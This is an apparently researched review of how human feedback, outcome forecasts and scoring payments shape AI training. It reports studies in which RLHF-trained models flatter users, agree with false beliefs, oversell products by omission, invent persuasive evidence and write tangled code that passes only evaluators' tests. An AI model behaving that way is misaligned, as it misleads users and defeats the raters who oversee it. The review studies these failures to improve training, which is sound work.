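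The study shows that real people respond to these two chatbots much as the simulated customers did. It doesn't show that people's hindsight ratings make good training data, because a language model supplied all the training feedback. Liang and colleagues checked that model against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. Its preferred shop matched the majority's choice all ten times. But if the true rate of agreement were only 75%, ten matches in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The participants also apparently chose a shop without learning any outcomes, so the check is better evidence of the model's immediate preferences than of its hindsight ones.

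The outcomes were also simpler than most consequences of real advice. A television either has 8K or doesn't, and the researchers had the answer in a table. But someone who changes careers on a chatbot's advice may not know for years whether the advice was right, and will never learn how the old career would have gone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with a long chain of effects will need more elaborate simulations.

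Even in the shop, hindsight training didn't prevent every misleading answer. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned one at $950 but left out another at $770. The customer bought the first and, on learning that it had adjustable racks, would have had no reason to complain. Showing the outcome of the chosen option exposes false claims about that option but not the omission of others. The researchers also tried showing judges full information about every option, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together. Real experience, unlike a simulator, can't provide that information.

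### Would paid forecasters have seen through it?

People who favour outcome forecasts can reply that nobody in these experiments had a reason to predict well. The judge said which shop gave better service, and neither the judge nor the participants earned anything for realising the chatbot might be wrong. A developer could instead have asked each customer for the probability that the television had 8K, and paid them under a proper scoring rule.

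In the television example, a customer who believes the chatbot and says 95% would earn an average of 37 cents under the Brier rule, while one who says 30% would earn 79 cents. After a few low payments, the first customer might start to discount the chatbot's claims. The developer could also stop hiring customers who never do.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tests part of this reply. Participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions were trivia, some were designed to mislead, and some asked for forecasts. While answering, most participants chatted with a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person who earned money for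 persuading them. Participants knew that the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

Participants chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35.4% when a person did. Some of them would have got those questions wrong anyway, but Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy compared with taking the quiz alone. The payment gave participants a reason to find the right answer, but the rules banned them from searching the web for it. Raters who can look up a television's specifications should do better, although much of their accuracy would then come from the search.

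The quiz also gives some support to the case for asking for forecasts. Claude's arguments became less persuasive as participants went through the questions, as we would expect if people learn to distrust an unreliable source. But people can also learn from experience to trust too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive but made no such difference for human advisers. An assistant that is right about easy questions could therefore gain more influence over raters' forecasts about hard ones.

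Persuasive writing may also stop people from using their own knowledge. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with help from an AI's predictions. Of those who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who also saw a neutral explanation, and lower among those who saw one written to persuade. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it is only suggestive.

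A scoring rule pays raters to report what they believe, but a misled rater can honestly report a false belief. If the developer then uses the forecast as a reward, the assistant still gains by raising the forecast, whether or not the outcome improves. Under hindsight feedback, a false claim increases the assistant's reward only if it leads to an outcome the rater likes.

A developer could also collect both kinds of answer and compare them. In the study with 200 people, ratings of the RLHF chatbot fell by 1.09 points once participants learned the outcome, while ratings of the RLHS chatbot barely changed. A large drop would be a sign that a model had learned to oversell.

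### Training on resolved events without raters

If outcomes are available, a developer may not need raters to interpret them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a model called Qwen3-32B to forecast news events, using no human labels at all:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a past date and generated a question about something that would resolve later.
2. The model read only articles from before that date and made four separate forecasts.
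3. A second model, with access to later articles, determined what had happened.
4. Each forecast earned a logarithmic score, and training favoured the ones that beat the average of the four.

Suppose the event happened and the four forecasts were 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Their scores are −0.92, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.11, with an average of −0.47. Training makes the reasoning behind the last two forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the first two less likely. It favors the 90% forecast most, but would have penalized it most if the event hadn't happened, so overconfidence lowers the average score over many events.

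The model trained on 5,120 questions and was then tested on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its average squared error, or Brier score, fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The model had plenty of room to improve, since answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. But after training it also beat a model with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

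*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, also trains the model to look for evidence. The model searched a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. The study used 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market, which gave 3,965 combinations of event and date. On one benchmark, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These questions can have more than two answers, so the scores run higher than in *Future-as-Label*. The model got better both at finding relevant articles and at turning what it found into probabilities.

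Ye and colleagues also found that an ordinary training step can spoil a proper scoring rule. Many developers divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, to keep them on a similar scale. That spread can depend on what happened. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and scores vary twice as much when it happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread halves the weight of the cases where it happens:

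(0.7 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 2 + 0.3 ÷ 1) = 0.54

Training then pulls the model towards 54% instead of 70%, even though the scoring rule rewards honesty. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, this step made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model under five strictly proper rules and tested it on 965 questions. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, and the trained versions ranged from 0.165 to 0.173. The logarithmic rule gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, while a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% gave 0.095. Although all five rules in theory reward the same honest report, they steer a model differently when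 training is limited. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

Developers can use the same idea to train an assistant to forecast whether its own answers are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model for an answer and a confidence level, q, and rewarded it with:

reward = correct − (q − correct)², where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

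If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and earn 0. On questions that required combining several passages of text, calibration error was 0.03 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

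All these methods need a large supply of settled questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes outcomes as a sparse and noisy reward that gives little information about which step of the reasoning was good. It adds that, in some setups, outcomes may encourage a model to repeat the usual rate for that kind of event. Advice is also harder to evaluate than forecasts. An election has one result whatever a forecaster predicts, but a developer comparing two pieces of advice needs to know what would have happened under each, and the same user can't follow both.

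A model trained on resolved events can still help in that situation by doing the predicting that raters do now. It could forecast what each piece of advice would lead to, or serve as the simulator for hindsight feedback.

### What human forecasts still add

Whether developers should make that switch depends partly on who predicts better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

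People still did better individually, and professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bots' result also depended on picking the best bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Another comparison has a similar result but a weaker human baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work as a team and update regularly. It also points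 out that some models may just copy prediction markets, since one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Wilson's contest avoids the first objection because its professionals forecast in the same season as the bots.

Most annotators are not professional forecasters, so the best bots would probably beat them at predicting public events. A bot can also forecast every response in a training run, which no team of ten people could do. But contests on public events are weak evidence of who would better predict whether a particular user will find a reply helpful or a particular project will keep a patch. A programmer who maintains the invoicing program may know that the team is about to replace the whole address module, which a bot couldn't learn from a news archive.

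A less accurate forecaster can still be useful if their mistakes differ from those of the forecaster they're combined with. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging them halves the mean squared error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 10%. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's errors on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated with those of language models. Telling a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

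Byun and Wilder also show why this matters more when nobody knows how good the AI's forecasts are. A person who knows how their own forecasts and the AI's relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in the AI's. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of benefiting only if their errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, or if the AI is accurate enough, and they are inaccurate enough, to outweigh a positive correlation.

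A developer can use old cases to test whether human forecasts improve on a bot's. It could ask programmers and a bot to forecast whether last year's patches survived, then check whether combining their forecasts gives a better Brier score than the bot gets alone. If it doesn't, the developer could leave the forecasting to the bot and pay the programmers to look at the outcomes and say which they prefer.

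## Whether forecasts carry less bias than preferences

Raters can misjudge a response, for example by believing a false claim, or they can judge it correctly and still reward something the developer doesn't want, such as flattery. Asking for a forecast can keep flattery from influencing the answer, because a rater can expect a patch to survive without liking it. But it doesn't make false claims easier to spot. Even a programmer who knows the codebase well may prefer patch B because its description is confidently worded, and may forecast that it will survive for the same reason.

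### Agreement with the user

Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 preference labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how much each feature influenced raters' choices. Their statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. All else being equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

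Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from people who compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by raters in five countries. The table shows how often raters chose the more agreeable response minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

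| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless because raters favour responses that agree with users who are right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement with moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter. For example, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request themselves, while Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the instructions.

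Even a weak bias in the labels can become a strong one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the simplest case, all the responses that agree with a false belief earn one reward and all the responses that correct it earn another. Then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and a weaker KL penalty makes it larger. Suppose a model agrees with some false belief 40% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the response that agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After training, the model agrees 50% of the time if β is 1 and 84% of the time if β is 5. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% when β is 5, so the danger is greatest where the model was already unsure.

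Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues optimised against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell.

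Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour a false answer because agreement seems kinder or more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's false belief. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. They didn't test this, but it fits the large gap in Chatbot Arena. If they are right, the users whom Cai and Li consider the best judges of answers to their own questions are also the easiest to flatter.

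Asking for a forecast addresses only one of these causes. A rater who has to predict whether the taxpayer will be fined can ignore how supportive the reply sounds. But a rater who believes the same wrong deadline as the taxpayer will still predict no fine.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the updated model was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

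The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused.

Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

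Accurate forecasts of users' ratings would have favoured the update too. To catch the problem, OpenAI would have needed raters to forecast a later outcome, such as whether users would regret acting on the model's advice. The episode is also some evidence for using stated preferences, because only experts giving their impressions noticed anything wrong.

### Confident and persuasive answers

Raters also trust responses that sound confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly by language models, and a separate group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores most. Factual errors lowered them much less, so a developer who trained a model on those scores would reward accuracy only weakly.

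The researchers then told several models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. Responses that crowdworkers found more assertive tended to get higher quality scores (correlation 0.68). More importantly for forecasts, style also affected the separate group of crowdworkers who only marked errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a response sounded assertive. The crowdworkers also thought that cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although they contained fewer.

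Asking raters only whether a response is accurate stops them from giving accuracy too little weight. But they still judge accuracy partly by tone, and would probably do the same when forecasting whether advice will work.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) found a similar effect when people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. People were generally too optimistic, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the model's confidence reduced the error. A developer could do the same before showing responses to forecasters, provided the model's confidence is reliable.

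A model can also learn to exploit these weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people checking programs usually wrote only a few simple tests.

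Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged whether outputs were correct. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. The table compares outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
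| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models barely improved at the tasks. When answering questions, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When programming, they wrote tangled code that passed every test people thought to try.

These people reported how confident they were that an output was correct, from 0% to 100%, rather than stating preferences, and they earned more for being right. But the payment for judging programs encouraged exaggeration. Somebody who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty (0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1) but only $3.20 for choosing 75%, so their stated confidence is a poor guide to their real beliefs, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The payment still gave them a reason to judge correctly whether an output was right, though, and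 they misjudged more often after the model was trained.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), a later critique, challenges the training half of this study. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text, and the reward model didn't receive the passage. A model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing better. When the critics fixed these problems in the general-reward setup and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two training setups.

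The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade them, but after the critique it is much less certain that ordinary RLHF often produces such a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence that it can. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got a perfect satisfaction rating. Empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common in a shopping test.

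### Predicting what will help

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether people can forecast what will help them. The researchers showed people two AI-written plans for answering a maths or trivia question and asked which would help them answer more quickly and accurately. Each person then received one of the two plans at random and tried to follow it, using a calculator or a web search. The researchers worked out which plan was more helpful from people's speed and accuracy, adjusting for differences in skill. Altogether, 126 people made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts at 300 questions.

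People's choices identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People also did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so they weren't choosing the plans that suited them personally. They tended to choose shorter plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted which plan helped. After reading the 129 cases in which people favoured the less helpful plan, the researchers concluded that people had overlooked flaws, fallen for steps that looked appealing and avoided unfamiliar methods.

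Balepur and colleagues present this as evidence against training on preferences, but it is also evidence against unpaid forecasts, because they asked people which plan would help, which is a forecast. Participants could earn money by answering questions but not by picking the better plan. The measure of helpfulness was also noisy, with only about seven attempts per plan, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100%.

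People may also misjudge how satisfied they will be later. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, customers lowered their ratings of a chatbot after learning what they had bought. But their first ratings judged the service and were not forecasts, and customers might have been more cautious if asked directly to predict their later ratings.

### Predicting what other people will do

A developer could instead ask raters to predict how other people will react to a response. Direct tests of this with chatbots seem scarce, but economists have studied how well people predict one another's behaviour. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) recruited nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They offered each group of workers a different incentive, such as a bonus for each 100 points or a donation to charity. Forecasters saw the average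 scores under three incentives and predicted the averages for 15 others.

The forecasters were 208 academic experts, 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers. All of them could earn money for accuracy, so the study doesn't show how people forecast without that incentive.

A typical expert's forecasts were off by 8% of the average score. The average of all the experts' forecasts was off by 5% and beat 96% of the individual experts. PhD students did at least as well as the experts, undergraduates somewhat worse, business students worse still and online workers much worse.

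But this ranking disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope looked only at whether forecasters put the incentives in the right order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance, individuals in the expert, undergraduate, business and online groups all averaged about 0.4. When forecasts were averaged within each group, the experts scored 0.83 and the online workers 0.95. The online workers knew which incentives worked better but misjudged how hard people would work overall.

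Overestimating every outcome by the same amount may not matter for training. Suppose patch A has a 75% chance of surviving and patch B has a 65% chance, and a rater overestimates both by 15 points. The ten-point gap between the forecasts is still correct, and so is the difference in reward. The same rater needs to forecast both patches, because if an optimist judges A and a pessimist judges B, their errors won't cancel. Errors also distort the comparison when they depend on the response, as when a confident description makes one patch seem safer than the other.

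If raters are better at ordering options than at estimating probabilities, a developer could ask them "which patch is more likely to survive?" and take the overall survival rate from the version history. Raters would still be making a comparison, which is what makes preference labels easy to give, but the developer could later check their answers against what happened to the patches.

Credentials were a poor predictor of forecasting accuracy. Experts with more citations were, if anything, less accurate, although the experts had expected the opposite. Accuracy on one simple trial question was a much better predictor. DellaVigna and Pope used it, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the top 20% of undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the experts by 15% on other questions. A developer could choose raters in the same way.

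It is less clear how far these results carry over to chatbots. The forecasters predicted the average behaviour of about 550 people at a time, which varies less than one user's reaction to one reply. They also knew exactly what the workers would be doing, while a rater may know almost nothing about the user.

### Facts, rules and the wording of the question

Even if raters answer factual questions well, a developer who combines their answers by formula may not reach the verdict they would have given directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with invented rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each rule banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each setting they collected 2,000 images or short texts and had two groups of online workers judge them, with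 20 workers from each group judging every item:

- One group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then counted an item as a violation if the worker had marked any feature.
- The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

The factual answers produced more violations in all four settings. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. For 37.8% of the meals, the two groups' verdicts differed by more than chance would explain.

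Some of this gap could come from the formula. If workers wrongly marked each feature 5% of the time, 14% of harmless items would count as violations, because a mistake on any one of the three features is enough. But workers who had read the rule were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 features as present. Telling the other workers what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes suited an office, didn't close the gap. Models trained on the factual labels also judged items more harshly than people did.

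A reward built from outcome forecasts also combines raters' answers by formula. Balagopalan and colleagues asked about present features rather than future events, but their result suggests that this reward may rank responses differently than the same raters would if asked which was better. A programmer might forecast that a customer will report the crash again and still think the patch is good enough.

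The driving-game experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that preferences are sensitive to wording too. Forecast questions can at least name an event and a date, which leaves raters less to interpret.

### Correcting the errors that remain

The main advantage of forecasts is that a developer can find and correct their errors, even without changing how raters think. For example, a rater might give many patches an 80% chance of surviving. If 80% of those with plain descriptions survive but only 70% of those with confident descriptions do, the developer can subtract ten points from that rater's future forecasts for patches with confident descriptions. The developer would need about 150 resolved patches of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error, so pooling forecasts from similar raters would help.

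The same records can reveal overconfidence. A rater who gives two outcomes chances of 80% and 20% when the true chances are 60% and 40% ranks them correctly but triples the gap between them, which matters when the developer weighs survival against other outcomes. If events that the rater calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time, the developer can treat the rater's next 80% forecast as 60%.

Preference labels offer no such check. The analysis by Sharma and colleagues can show that raters favour responses that match the user's beliefs, but not when they are wrong to do so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to judge separately whether each user's claim was valid. The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose also depends on outside information:

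corrected reward = original reward − λ, if the response agrees with a false belief

They prove that, with λ set correctly, this is the smallest change that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. They haven't tested it in training, and it requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement.

A developer can look up the deadline for a tax return and apply the penalty. If raters simply like breezy condolence messages, no later event will prove them wrong, so the developer can only accept their taste, overrule it or ask different people.

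## Whether scoring payments make reports more honest and accurate

A rater who forecasts an 80% chance that a patch will survive may be wrong because they believed 60%, because they barely read the patch, or because they read it carefully but don't know the codebase. Scoring payments might solve the first two problems by making raters more honest or more diligent. They can't give a rater missing knowledge, but a developer may be able to use the scores to find raters who have it.

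Economists and psychologists have tested these payments on students and paid online workers. None of their experiments involved training an AI model, and few used tasks much like annotation.

### Showing people the formula

To measure honesty separately from effort and skill, researchers can tell people a probability and pay them to report it back. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, did this with students in Pittsburgh. They paid them under the lottery version of the Brier rule, which Hossain and Okui had designed to keep risk-averse forecasters honest. Each of ten rounds worked as follows:

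1. A computer chose either a red urn or a blue urn. The screen showed the chance that it had chosen red, for example eight in ten.
2. Participants reported how likely they thought red was. The correct answer was the number on the screen.
3. They saw two balls from the chosen urn, one at a time, and reported a new probability after each.
4. A report that turned out more accurate gave them a better chance of winning $8.

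Every participant read that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. The groups had about 60 people each and differed only in what else they learned about the payment. The table shows how often the report in step 2 differed from the number on the screen.

| What participants learned | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
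| The same, plus a calculator that combined the chances | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| How the prize draw worked, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty gave the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Only 15% of the people who saw all the numbers were honest in every round, compared with 50% of those who saw none. The false reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and when people knew the numbers, their reports tended to be off in the direction of 50%.

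A small misreport lowers the chance of winning so little that even a weak preference for safety can outweigh the loss, which helps explain why people misreport. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% will win 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%. The overall chance falls to 83% because red is four times as likely as blue, but the change can look like a gain to someone who only compares the five points lost with the fifteen gained. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance whichever urn it is, and several participants wrote afterwards that they had liked this certainty. The calculator helped somewhat, which suggests that part of the problem was arithmetic. People's attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

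The researchers also tested the ordinary Brier rule, which pays money instead of chances to win. Showing people the payment amounts raised the share of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

The pull towards 50% also appeared when people had to work out a probability for themselves, as raters usually do. After seeing balls drawn from the urn, people who knew the payment numbers reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases where the right answer was well away from 50%, compared with 2.9% for people who didn't know them.

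This bias would shrink the differences between forecasts for different responses. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports moved about 29% of the way to 50% when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and about 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. If raters behaved the same way, patches with survival chances of 80% and 70% would get average forecasts of about 71% and 67%, shrinking the gap from 10 percentage points to about 4. A developer could correct for this using patches whose outcomes are known, but could not do the same for events that nobody ever checks.

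Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the centre. They did not recruit new participants, so their report rules out mistakes in the analysis but doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way.

The experiment compares ways of explaining a payment. Everyone in it could win the $8, and with no unpaid group, it can't show whether paying people makes them less honest. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people paid under proper rules reported more accurately than people paid nothing for accuracy. Step 2 of the task also required no effort, so one of the main reasons for paying raters by score, to encourage effort, didn't apply.

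The simplest response is to tell raters that honesty pays best and offer the formula to anyone who asks. In the group without numbers, one of the 60 people asked. The researchers are uneasy about this, since an incentive is supposed to work because people understand it. The approach may also stop working over time. In another group, which was told nothing about the numbers at the start but saw their chance of winning after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Raters who see a score for every patch might learn to hedge in the same way, so a developer would do better to show them a monthly total.

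Another option is to ask a yes-or-no question. If a rater earns $1 for correctly predicting whether a patch will survive, someone who believes it has an 80% chance expects 80 cents for saying yes and 20 cents for saying no, so it is easy to see that the honest answer pays more. But the developer then learns only that the rater thinks survival is more likely than not. To approximate a probability, the developer would have to ask about several thresholds or ask several raters.

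### Announcing that honesty pays

Peer prediction rules are much harder to explain than the Brier rule. Prelec suggested leaving the formula of the Bayesian truth serum out of the instructions and assuring people that they will earn the most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that nearly all trials of the truth serum use it. These trials therefore test whether people respond to the announcement. A researcher who made the same announcement and then paid bonuses at random would presumably get much the same answers.

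In a 2017 trial that Lehmann reviews, Frank and colleagues told online workers that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth telling, and that the third of workers with the best scores would get an extra 50 cents. The workers flipped coins and rolled dice at home and reported the results, earning more for heads and for high numbers. Nobody could check any single report, but too many heads across the group would reveal lying. The announcement reduced exaggeration, and showing workers their truth-serum scores as they went along added little.

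Weaver and Prelec found larger effects in their 2013 experiments. They asked people which names and technical terms they recognized, including some invented ones. Paying some participants a small amount for each item they claimed to know led them to claim more of the invented ones. Adding the announcement removed almost all of that increase.

Two experiments on donations let us compare what people say with what they do when the money is real. In one, by Weaver and Prelec, participants said how much of their earnings they would give away. In the other, by Barrage and Lee, students voted on whether a group should donate to a public good. The figures in the table come from Lehmann's review.

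| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation | Hypothetical, with the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The announcement closed about nine tenths of the gap in the first experiment and a little over a third in the second. In the second, telling students beforehand that people tend to overstate their generosity worked equally well and cost nothing.

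In all of these trials people had a reason to lie, either for money or to look good. The announcement matters less when people have no such reason. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found that it made no difference to people's answers about their own health, well-being and languages. But people who had read the announcement were slightly less likely to keep an answer that the survey form had already selected, which looks more like an effect on attention than on honesty.

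The best-designed test on questions of opinion found no effect. An earlier study by Schoenegger had reported that the truth serum changed people's answers to four of seven questions from experimental philosophy, such as whether torture can be permissible. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, fixed their methods and analysis in advance and tried to repeat the result with 706 people in Britain. They divided them into four groups:

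- One group received a flat fee.
- Another could also earn a £1 bonus for answers in the top third for "quality", with no mention of truth.
- A third predicted how other people would answer each question, for no extra money.
- The last made the same predictions, read the truth-serum announcement and could earn the £1 bonus.

Answers in the truth-serum group did not differ significantly from those in the flat-fee group on any of the seven questions. However, one question narrowly missed the significance threshold (a p-value of 0.007006 against a limit of 0.007), and the average effect was about three quarters as large as in the original study. Schoenegger and Verheyen therefore don't rule out a smaller effect. The second study reused the original seven questions and changed only the response scale of one, although Lehmann describes it as using different questions, which would help explain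 the failure to replicate.

Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because nobody knows what people truly think about determinism, and a shift in their answers might make them more honest or less. The group that only made predictions differed from the flat-fee group on one question, which is weak evidence that guessing other people's answers can change one's own. Adding Prelec's second question to every comparison might therefore alter the preferences a developer wants to measure.

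Annotators seldom have much reason to lie about which of two responses they prefer, and are more tempted to skim. Promising them that honest answers earn more would help most when they want to please someone, for example because they suspect the company wants its newest model to win, or when a truthful answer is embarrassing.

### Whether the formula does anything by itself

A few trials come closer to testing the formula. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants read no announcement and learned about the payment only from the scores they saw after each question. They claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned something from the scores. The experiment had 27 participants, according to Schoenegger and Verheyen.

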